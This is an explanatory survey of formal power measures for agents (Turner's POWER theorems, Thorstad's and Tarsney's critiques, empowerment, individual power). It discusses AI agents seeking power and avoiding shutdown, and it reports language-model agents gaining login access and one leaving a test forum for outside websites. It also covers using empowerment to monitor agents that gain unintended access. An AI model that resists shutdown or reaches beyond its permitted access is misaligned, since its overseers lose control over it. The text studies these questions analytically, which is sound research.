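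This symmetry requires the larger set to contain a copy that matches the smaller one step for step. Three end states behind a corridor contain no such copy of two nearby end states, which is why the ranking in the earlier example could reverse. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy, and they prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In that version, only the loops in which an agent can end up need to match, not the routes to them.

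Shutdown is a single loop that the agent can't leave, so the long-run version applies to it easily. In Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost may die at once by going left but can reach thousands of loops by going another way. Most rearrangements of any reward function make it optimal not to go left, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet when rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. Gaining options can take an agent out of its way. Someone who wants to go to the village shop has no reason to drive to the motorway junction first, even though she could reach many more places from there.

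"At least half" is also a weak guarantee. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that the proportion rises as more power is at stake. It also extends the results to agents that don't behave optimally, provided they are *retargetable*, meaning that changing some setting can redirect them from one outcome to another. This matters because learned policies are rarely optimal. Even so, Turner and colleagues say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

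### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether results like these support the fear that AI agents will disempower humanity. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

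Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power could be useful to an AI agent that still wouldn't cause a catastrophe to get it.

POWER isn't enough to establish the last claim, because it is only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. An agent that wanted to help humanity or drink green tea would also find it useful. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they admit that they don't yet formally understand when or why this would disempower anyone. This objection therefore counts against the conjecture but not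 the theorem.

Thorstad's next objection does affect the theorem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it only carries out harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in.

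If this is right, designers can easily make agents harmless. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and the next. But then counting states is a poor guide to what agents want, and we can't conclude that they will avoid shutdown merely because a researcher represented it as one state.

The last column of the table shows the same problem. When every state in a group is equally good, having a thousand of them is worth no more than having one. A defender of the theorem could reply that most goals concern the world outside the agent, where an agent that is still running can bring about outcomes that really differ. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals, and the counting argument was attractive because it seemed to need very few such assumptions.

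Thorstad also denies that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its goals. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but Thorstad doesn't have that goal, and this isn't just luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would increase the number of rearrangements that favour a crime without making him any more likely to commit one. Likewise, an agent's training could make some goals far more likely than others.

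An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), makes related objections. It argues that the theorems leave out the judgement designers use when choosing what to reward. It also objects that the theorems assume agents are clever enough to overpower humanity, yet model them as simple reward-maximizers with little moral understanding.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate these points. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only if we have no other information, but that we have some because designers try to specify good goals. They add that it may be hard to find a rearrangement that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

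Thorstad is more optimistic, partly because current language models understand moral reasons. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer in a conversation may not match what it does when it can act. Turner notes more generally in his dissertation that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. Thorstad is right, though, that the theorem can't settle the matter, because how often agents end up with goals that favour seizing power depends on how people train them, and the theorem doesn't model training.

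Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may not predict much.

POWER can still be a useful measure even if forecasts based on it are wrong. But Dreamland reveals a weakness in the measure as well as in the forecast, because the score depends on how finely someone divides the world into states.

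### When another agent is in the maze

So far the agent has been alone, and its POWER has been a form of power *to*. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, add a second agent to the environment, calling one simulated agent the human and the other the AI. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while alone in a maze. The AI then learns its best policies against a human whose behaviour is fixed. Each agent's POWER is the average future reward it can expect when both follow the policies they have learned.

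The maze has 31 open cells, so the two agents can occupy 961 combinations of positions. Both agents discounted future rewards heavily, with γ at 0.1, and the researchers drew the agents' reward functions independently. In one comparison, with the human in the same cell both times, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI was in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI was at a junction, where the AI could move in more directions.

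The human had lost POWER without moving. Across all positions, the two agents' POWERs had a correlation of −0.54, although their goals were statistically unrelated. This is partly because each agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions. An AI with more freedom to move can more easily bring about the combinations of positions it prefers, and the human usually prefers different ones. If the two agents had identical goals, the AI's freedom would help the human.

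The scores also depend on the physical rules. When Harris and simonsdsuo forbade the agents to occupy the same cell, the human now had more POWER with the AI at the junction (0.651) than in the corridor (0.640), where the AI stood next to the human and blocked its way. Both agents did worse when they were close together, so they shared an interest in keeping apart, and the correlation weakened to −0.45.

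For patient agents (γ = 0.99), the same rule had the opposite effect, moving the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI scored highest where it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, which is much closer to power *over* someone.

These results come from one small maze and a set-up that favours the AI, because the human cannot adapt to it. But they show clearly that an agent's POWER depends on the other agents around it. Similarly, the vervet monkey lost grooming when a second monkey could open a food container, and the firm could safely wait only if no rival wanted the site.

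### Computing POWER for a crab or a supermarket chain

To compute POWER for a crab, a biologist would need a list of its possible states, described by details such as where it is, how hungry it is and whether it holds a burrow. She would also need to know which state each action leads to, which depends on what other crabs do. An economist would need the same information about a supermarket chain's shops, debts and prices, and about how its rivals respond. Both choose how much detail to include. A chain that can open or close each of 500 shops has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible states if the economist records whether each shop is open, and two if he records only whether the chain is solvent.

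They would then have to choose a step length and a discount rate. For the crab, they could base the discount rate on the risk of death. If half of all crabs survive each season, rewards next season should count for half as much. For the chain, the economist could use an interest rate. A rate of 5 percent a year gives a γ of about 0.95.

They would also have to decide how competent each agent is. Ordinary POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that this gives odd results for lotteries. Some policy picks the winning ticket, so ordinary POWER treats you as able to win, even though you don't know which policy that is. They therefore define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. With five end states and uniform rewards, an agent that moves at random scores 1/2. One that knows how to reach three of the end states scores 3/4, and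 one that knows how to reach all five scores 5/6. Somebody would have to find out by experiment what the crab can learn to do.

The hardest choice is the set of goals. The biologist could use a single reward function that counts expected offspring. The crab's POWER would then be the reproductive success it could achieve by behaving optimally, which is close to fitness. The economist could use only profit, and the chain's POWER would be roughly what the business would earn under the best possible management. But with one goal each, neither number would measure the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the two would be in different units, offspring and dollars.

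Alternatively, the biologist and the economist could both average over many goals, drawing a reward for each outcome independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. Suppose the biologist lists three burrows that the crab could move into and stay in, and the economist lists three towns where the supermarket chain could settle. The crab and the chain would then each have a POWER of 3/4. The scores match because both lists have three entries, and they would still match if the chain were a hundred times larger.

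## What does empowerment measure, and can it be estimated for working AI agents?

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions could affect what the agent later observes. It doesn't require anyone to choose a set of goals first, as computing POWER for a crab or a supermarket chain does. The result is always in bits, a unit of information.

### Information about a sticky door

The calculation starts from *entropy*, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A door that is open a quarter of the time has an entropy of 0.81 bits, because anyone who guesses "shut" will usually be right. The formula is H = −Σ p·log₂p, where p is the probability of each outcome.

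*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose a robot stands at a sticky door. If it waits, the door stays shut, and if it pushes, the door opens half the time. The robot tosses a coin to decide which to do. The door then opens a quarter of the time, so our uncertainty is 0.81 bits before we know what the robot did. If we learn that it waited, we have no uncertainty left. If we learn that it pushed, we still have 1 bit. The average is 0.5 bits, so the robot's action gives us 0.31 bits of information about the door:

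I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A) = 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31

Here A is the action, S is what the robot's sensors later detect, and H(S|A) is the average uncertainty left about S once we know the action.

This figure depends on how often the robot pushes. If it pushed every time, we would learn nothing from knowing its action, and the mutual information would be zero. *Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information possible with any mixture of actions. Communications engineers use it to work out how fast a noisy line can reliably carry messages. For the door it is 0.32 bits, which the robot reaches by pushing 40 percent of the time.

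In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, write this as

𝔈 = max I(A;S), over all choices of p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of each action. Because of the maximum, the formula scores what an agent could do, whatever it actually does. Someone who never leaves an unlocked room has the same empowerment as someone who comes and goes. Likewise, an animal that nobody challenges can still score highly.

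### Finding the best mixture of actions

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is log₂ k, where k is the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so those two actions have the same result as staying put. The other two moves lead to new cells. The robot can therefore end up in three different cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

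If the robot chose all five actions equally often, it would stay put 60 percent of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. Adding a sixth action that did nothing would lower it further, although the robot could still reach the same cells. Choosing the mixture of actions that maximizes the mutual information avoids this, because duplicate actions don't change the maximum.

When results depend partly on chance, researchers find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. For the sticky door it works like this:

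1. Give each action the same probability.
2. Score each action by how much its results differ from the average results of all the actions. Waiting scores 0.42 bits and pushing 0.21.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The probability of pushing falls from 50 to 46 percent.
4. Repeat until the result stops changing. Pushing settles at 40 percent, where both actions score 0.32 bits.

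Unlike POWER, empowerment has a natural zero, at which nothing the agent does affects what it senses. But ratios between agents depend on the unit. An agent with 4 bits has twice the power of an agent with 2 bits if we count bits, but four times the power if we count distinguishable results, because 4 bits correspond to 16 results and 2 bits to 4.

### Horizon, sensors and detail

An agent's empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead the researcher looks. Over one step, a robot in a tiny room with walls just beyond its reach scores the same as a robot in an open field. In the 100-cell maze that Klyubin and his co-authors used, empowerment over five steps ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which corresponds to between 11 and 46 reachable cells. Cells with high scores tended to be closer to the rest of the maze. Over 100 steps, the robot can reach every cell from every other, so they all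 score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the measure no longer distinguishes a dead end from a crossroads.

Empowerment depends just as much on an agent's sensors. Klyubin and colleagues put a box in the middle of an open grid. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment was higher near the box. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere, even though the agent could change the world just as much. Empowerment counts only effects the agent can sense, so by this measure a factory that poisons a river has no power over the fish if nobody at the factory ever finds out.

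The third choice is how finely to distinguish results. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) point out in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* that when positions vary continuously and results are certain, each action usually leads to a slightly different position, so every state gets the maximum score. They therefore add a little random noise, which they interpret as limited precision in the agent's sensors or movements.

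The amount of noise affects the score. *C-STEP* (2026) gives the formula

capacity = max h(S′) − ln(ε√(2πe))

where h(S′) measures how widely the agent can spread its results and ε is the size of the noise. Halving ε adds ln 2, which is one bit, to every state's score. The states stay in the same order, so a robot that only needs to find its best position can ignore the problem. But a comparison between two kinds of agent can't ignore it. The supermarket chain with 500 shops, for example, has 500 bits of empowerment if the economist tracks each shop, and at most 1 if he tracks only whether the chain is solvent.

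### Bacteria, chimpanzees and a robot dog

Klyubin and his co-authors meant empowerment to apply to anything that acts and senses. Their examples included the sugar around a bacterium, social status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account.

Salge and colleagues set out two hypotheses about biology, that organisms with no particular goal behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment and that natural selection tends to increase it. Selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation, so selection could have favoured a general preference for keeping options open. Empowerment would then be a stand-in for fitness that an animal could respond to within its own lifetime. Salge and colleagues say the evidence doesn't yet settle either hypothesis.

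Most of the evidence Salge and colleagues review comes from simulations. In one, Klyubin and his co-authors used an evolutionary algorithm to arrange an agent's sensors to maximize its empowerment. Near the source of a marker substance, the resulting arrangement located the source, but farther away it gave only the source's direction. These arrangements look sensible, but the algorithm selected for empowerment directly, so the result can't show that natural selection favors empowerment. For real robots, Salge and colleagues mention only a basic demonstration with AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

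### Other agents as noise

Empowerment originally described one agent at a time. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, extend it to several by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment is

½ log₂(1 + signal/noise)

If the agent's signal has a strength of 15 and the background noise a strength of 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour's movements raise the noise to 5, the agent's empowerment falls to 1 bit, although its signal is as strong as before.

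Each agent's best mixture of actions now depends on what the others do. The method computes the best mixture for each agent in turn, holding the others fixed, and repeats this until no agent can gain by changing its own. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that actions only slightly disturb how the system would move by itself.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two agents, each controlling a pendulum with a motor at its hinge. An elastic tendon joined the pendulums. Each agent's empowerment measured its control over its own pendulum's angle. When both agents maximized their own empowerment, a pendulum with a much stronger motor usually swung upright and held the other down. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could stand upright, but each agent generally had less empowerment than one with a dominant pendulum. When the right-hand agent instead maximized the left-hand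 agent's empowerment, the left-hand pendulum could stand upright with a motor that would otherwise have been too weak.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn in the direction their neighbours were heading. As the flock lined up, average empowerment over direction fell. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. They leave comparisons with real flocks and swarms to future work.

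The stronger pendulum had power *over* the weaker one, but its empowerment score measured only control of its own angle. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but they haven't yet tried this.

### Estimates for language-model agents

In a language-model agent, a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action such as clicking a link, and then reads the result. Nobody can list every page such an agent might see, so *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates empowerment from logs of the agent's behaviour.

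The EELMA method first converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that different descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then trains a neural network to pick out the agent's actual later observation from a batch of candidates. The network does this once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a large effect.

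EELMA uses the actions the agent tends to choose instead of estimating the maximum in Klyubin's definition. Song and colleagues call the result *effective empowerment*. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that empowerment proper depends on the state, the rules of the environment and the available actions, not on the agent's policy.

The difference matters for safety. If an agent always does the same thing in a given state, its effective empowerment there is zero, however drastic the action, because we can predict the action from the state alone. An agent that deleted a company's records at every opportunity would score zero at those moments, as would an agent that could delete them but never did.

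Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two text games small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, the agent pushed boxes around a small grid, and in the other it played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. EELMA's estimates ranked game positions in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of .80 to .94. As the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the maximum, which they calculated with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The agents didn't make good use of the options available in the harder games.

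The paper reports that the method also copes with varied wording. But in an appendix, rewording the descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi reduced the average estimate from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, compared with a directly calculated value of 0.295 bits. The method worked much better on the grid.

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with *discounted reward*, which gives less credit for success that takes more steps. The rank correlation was high on three of the four kinds of website, between .83 and .94, but these figures come from only four language models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship.

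| Website | Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 |
| Forum | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| Forum | o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 15.5% | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 12.8% | 0.066 | 0.69 |
| Shopping | o3 | 15.0% | 0.059 | 0.55 |

On the forum, o3 completed the most tasks of these three models but had the lowest empowerment. On the shopping site, GPT-4o completed the fewest tasks but had the highest empowerment. The strong correlations therefore depend partly on giving extra credit for speed. All three models are now old, and none completed a fifth of its tasks on any site.

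When Song and colleagues pooled all sixteen combinations of model and website, the correlation between empowerment and discounted reward fell to .39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse, reaching .16 at most. But the drop suggests that the same number of bits corresponds to different levels of success on a forum and in a shop. Since measurement invariance fails between two websites, it would be rash to assume that it holds between a program and a company.

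Another test, τ-bench, has agents handle customer service with software tools. In the airline tasks, larger models had higher empowerment and did better. In the retail tasks, where all the models failed almost every time, smaller models had higher empowerment. The smaller models tried to use tools that didn't exist, and EELMA counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

In later work, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the maximum itself from stored data. Their method, presented in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, learns behaviours that lead to futures as different as possible and measures how well those futures can be told apart. They apply it to simulated control tasks rather than language-model agents, and report that a version of EELMA adapted to those tasks works poorly. Another later paper, *Training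 LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), uses empowerment as a training objective for a coding assistant, with the aim of enabling its user to do more.

### Ability, access and power

People who run AI agents can also keep simpler records. They can test which tasks an agent completes, list its permissions, and log its spending, its computing time and the accounts it opens. The tests measure the agent's ability, and the other records cover its resources.

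Power is distinct from both ability and resources. Suppose two copies of the same model are running, and only one has an administrator's password for an online shop. They would get the same score on any test of ability, but only the copy with the password can change the shop's prices. The password would be useless, though, to an agent that couldn't work out how to log in. Robert Dahl distinguished a president's resources from the president's power for a similar reason.

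Song and colleagues ran an experiment that shows which records would detect a gain in access. They removed the automatic login from WebArena's shop-administration site, so agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 when it couldn't. GPT-4o-mini, with the same memory, failed in all 182. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits per run, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (Mutual information can't really be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error.)

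| Record | Would it show the successful login? |
|---|---|
| Score on an earlier test of ability | No, because the model is the same before and after |
| List of permissions | Only if somebody updates it |
| Money and computing time | No, unless the agent goes on to use more of either |
| Log of accounts opened | Yes |
| Effective empowerment | Yes, on average |
| Maximum empowerment | Yes over a few steps, but hardly over many |

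The last row depends on the horizon. Over many steps, the best strategy includes fetching the password, so an agent that can reach the password page has nearly as much empowerment before the login as after it. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. This agent has the objective kind from the start but lacks the subjective kind until it learns that the password is there.

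Song and colleagues suggest that effective empowerment could help detect agents that gain more access than anyone intended. The login doesn't quite test this, because the agents needed to log in to do their tasks, and the general instructions printed in the paper include the address of the password page.

Their forum tests include something closer to unintended access. In 43 of 106 runs, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation forum and opened outside addresses, most often the real Reddit. A list of permissions would have missed this if whoever wrote it assumed the agent would stay inside the test, and a test of ability would have shown only that the agent did badly. A log of the addresses it visited would have shown the departure at once.

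The agent's empowerment was higher than its poor results would predict, which Song and colleagues attribute to the variety of outside pages. But empowerment doesn't distinguish between reading a page and changing one, since both affect what an agent sees next. It can also be high when an agent can't achieve any of its goals, as Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. An agent that can only choose which of a thousand different pages to read has about 10 bits of empowerment, while one that can only approve or refuse a billion-dollar payment has 1 bit.

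## Do the formal measures rank the same situations in the same order?

POWER is an average reward and empowerment is a number of bits, so their scores can't match as Perrin's values of N did. The two measures could still rank a pair of situations in the same order. This is most likely when one situation offers everything the other offers and more. For example, a library card that works at every branch in the county is better than a card that works at only one, whatever its holder wants to read. A ranking that covers only cases like this is called the *inclusion order*.

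### Three donors and a mayor

Tarsney describes a situation by the *lotteries* an agent can choose from. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Suppose X, Y and Z are standing for mayor, each with a one-in-three chance of winning. A donor with a little money can raise any one candidate's chance to 40 percent, leaving the others with 30 percent each. A richer donor can raise it to 50 percent, leaving the others with 25 percent each. The richer donor could also spend less and bring about any lottery the poorer donor can, so she has more power by *inclusion*.

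She also has more power in a stricter sense, which Tarsney calls *interiority*. She can match any lottery the poorer donor chooses and then shift a little more probability from any candidate to any other. If her extra money could only help X, she would still have more power by inclusion, but the money would be useless to her if she wanted Y to win and disliked X and Z equally.

Suppose one donor can help only X, up to 40 percent, and another can help only Y, up to 50 percent. Neither can produce every lottery the other can. But if we swap the names X and Y, the donor who helps Y can do everything the other can and more. That donor therefore has more power by *permuted inclusion*, which ignores which particular outcomes an agent can influence.

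Tarsney then asks which situation we would expect an agent to choose if we knew nothing about its goals. He assumes that the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected value and that its goals are random, in the sense that every set of values is possible and any set is as likely as the same values rearranged among the outcomes. He also assumes that the agent cares about something.

| Notion of power | The more powerful situation offers | A random agent that can choose between the two |
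|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Is more likely to choose the more powerful one |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | Is almost certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

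The guarantee for permuted inclusion is weak because the extra lotteries may only help agents who would have chosen the larger option anyway. In Tarsney's example, the first option is a lottery that gives X, Y and Z chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y in the first option produces one of the lotteries in the second, so the second includes the first under permutation. But everyone who prefers X to Y takes the first option, and everyone who prefers Y to X takes the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second option more likely to be chosen.

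The inclusion order applies to several commonly listed convergent instrumental goals. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, whatever happens without it. If it had survived, it could usually have got the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information can't reduce an agent's power, because the agent can ignore it. But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them.

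### No complete ranking predicts what agents choose

Tarsney also proves that filling all these gaps requires knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose four candidates are standing for election, and an agent can become either a scandalmonger or a patron. A scandalmonger can knock out any one candidate, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance of winning each. A patron can raise any one candidate's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

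An agent who is easy to please dreads one of the four candidates for mayor and likes the other three equally. She is certain to get a mayor she likes if she is a scandalmonger, but has a 5/6 chance if she is a patron. An agent who is hard to please likes one candidate and thinks the other three are equally bad. He has a 1/3 chance of getting the mayor he wants as a scandalmonger and a 1/2 chance as a patron.

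Nearly all agents will become scandalmongers if nearly all are easy to please, and patrons if nearly all are hard to please. Either could be true even if we know nothing about which candidate an agent likes. So whether a ranking puts scandalmongers above, below or level with patrons, it will be wrong about some population of agents. No ranking of all situations can therefore be a convergent instrumental goal, even in the weak sense that random agents are at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one.

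People can still invent a measure that gives every situation a number. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to each set, and averages the results. In our example, the scandalmonger and the patron both score 0.646, but that doesn't mean agents are equally likely to choose either role.

The gaps matter less for an agent that could gain almost complete control. An agent that can make any outcome certain can also produce any lottery over outcomes, so its options include every other agent's and it ranks at least as high as any of them. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about such agents than about agents with many rivals, who usually have to give something up to gain power. But complete control in his sense needn't come at anyone's expense. For example, if a group of friends would accept any pizza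 topping that one of them suggested, each of them has complete control over the topping.

### Where the measures have to agree

Oberman (2026) explains in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* how the inclusion order relates to measures like POWER and empowerment. The paper is about people who come to rely on an AI adviser, but its two-layer definition of power applies more widely.

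Layer 1 is the inclusion order on the sets of futures an agent can bring about. It doesn't rank a rich person who can't leave the house against a poor person who can go anywhere, because each has options the other lacks. Layer 2 consists of measures that give every set of futures a number, and never give a set a lower number than one it includes. These measures can rank the two people, but only because somebody has added information, such as a list of goals.

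POWER and empowerment are both in Layer 2. If one situation includes all the options of another, an agent can do at least as well there whatever its goal is, so its POWER, which averages over goals, can't be lower. Its empowerment can't be lower either, because the agent could ignore the additional options. Oberman concludes that Layer 2 measures can disagree only about pairs in which neither situation includes all the other's options.

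Empowerment and POWER may agree only in the sense that they never rank two situations in opposite orders. A third burrow raises a crab's empowerment, but it doesn't raise the crab's POWER if every burrow is equally good for every goal. Oberman's conclusion also excludes measures that can fall when an agent gains options, such as effective empowerment, which depends on what the agent tends to do. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two doors has 1 bit of effective empowerment. If we add a third door and the agent always takes it, that falls to zero.

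Inclusion can hardly ever rank agents of different kinds, because each can usually bring about outcomes that the other can't. A crab can spend the night in a burrow, and a supermarket chain can open a shop in Leeds. Permuted inclusion ignores which outcomes these are and compares only the structure of the agents' choices, but its answer depends on how finely someone has divided each agent's outcomes. Two measures may therefore disagree about a crab and a supermarket chain even if both work well for crabs.

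### Sixteen towns or two

POWER and empowerment can rank the same situations differently. In a simple example, a traveller can take one coach and must stay wherever it leaves her. Station A has coaches to sixteen towns, but seven coaches in ten break down at the same lay-by, whatever their destination. Station B has coaches to only two of those towns, but they always arrive.

Inclusion doesn't rank the stations, because a traveller at B can be certain of reaching a town, which nobody at A can, while a traveller at A has some chance of reaching fourteen towns that B doesn't serve. Relabelling the places doesn't change this, because whatever they are called, A offers no certain outcome and B offers only two places.

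To calculate empowerment at A, suppose the traveller is equally likely to choose any of the sixteen towns. Before we see her ticket, we have 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the coach will break down. If it doesn't, which happens three times in ten, we have another 4 bits about which town she will reach. The total is 0.88 + 0.3 × 4, or 2.08 bits. Once we see her ticket, only the 0.88 bits about the breakdown remain, so seeing it removes 1.2 bits. No other way of choosing tickets would remove more, so empowerment at A is 1.2 bits. At B, it is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

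For POWER, let the value of each place be an independent draw, with every number from 0 to 1 equally likely. The best of sixteen towns is then worth 16/17 on average, and the lay-by is worth 1/2. POWER is therefore

0.3 × 16/17 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.632

at A, and 2/3, or 0.667, at B. So A has more empowerment and B has more POWER.

More than half of A's POWER comes from the lay-by, where the traveller ends up regardless of what she does. Oberman similarly objects that a state that gives an agent a lot of reward has high POWER even if the agent controls nothing. The lay-by adds nothing to A's empowerment, but empowerment doesn't measure whether the traveller gets what she wants.

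The two measures disagree only if between 25 and 38 percent of A's coaches arrive. Below that range both rank B first, and above it both rank A first. The disagreement also depends on the traveller's goals. Suppose each place has a 1 in 100 chance of being worth 1 to her and is otherwise worth nothing. The chance that at least one of the sixteen towns is worth going to is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 0.149, so POWER at A is 0.3 × 0.149 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 0.052. At B it is 0.020. POWER now ranks A first, as empowerment does, although it ranked B first for the other set of goals.

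### Counting the goals a person can attain

A third measure, *individual power*, counts how many goals a person could attain. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, designed it as part of an objective for AI systems that would preserve people's power without having to know what they want. For each possible goal *g*, they take the probability C(g) that the person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

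I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the possible goals and the exponent ζ determines how much reliability matters. A person who can be sure of attaining whichever of four goals she chooses has a power of log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions they think any such measure should meet. The measure should treat all goals alike, and adding an unattainable goal should change nothing. The powers of two unrelated situations should add up. The measure should also rise if a goal that is already likely becomes more likely while a less likely goal loses the same amount of probability. Together with some technical conditions, this preference for reliability requires an exponent above 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

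*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose the coin tosses have four different outcomes between them. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/2)², or 1, for the coin tosses. Individual power is therefore 1 bit for the certain outcomes and zero for the coin tosses, while empowerment is 1 bit for both.

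For the coach stations, we can treat ending up in each of the sixteen towns, or at the lay-by, as a possible goal and ignore delay. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 16 × 0.3² + 0.7² = 1.93 at A and 2 at B, so B is slightly ahead. With an exponent of 1, the sum at A is 5.5, which puts A far ahead.

| Measure | Station A | Station B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1.2 bits | 1 bit | A |
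| POWER, values uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.632 | 0.667 | B |
| POWER, each place worth 1 with a chance of 1 in 100 | 0.052 | 0.020 | A |
| POWER, exactly one of the seventeen places worth 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | A |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 2.46 bits | 1 bit | A |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 0.95 bits | 1 bit | B |

Under Heitzig and Potham's conditions, either station can give more power. The conditions require only that the exponent be above 1, and A gives more power until the exponent reaches about 1.96. Somebody with a weaker preference for reliability than that would still choose A.

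If exactly one place is worth anything to the traveller, and each place is equally likely to be that one, POWER is her average chance of reaching the place she wants. Individual power with an exponent of 1 is the logarithm of the sum of the same chances. For a single choice by a rational person, the two measures therefore rank situations in the same order, provided the list of goals is fixed.

Heitzig and Potham also prove that in such a case individual power with an exponent of 1 is never less than empowerment. For higher exponents, they compare it with empowerment minus a penalty for unreliable results. With an exponent of 2, the penalty at A is the 0.88 bits of uncertainty that remain after we see the ticket. This lowers A's empowerment to 0.32 bits, while B's stays at 1 bit, so the penalty reverses the ranking.

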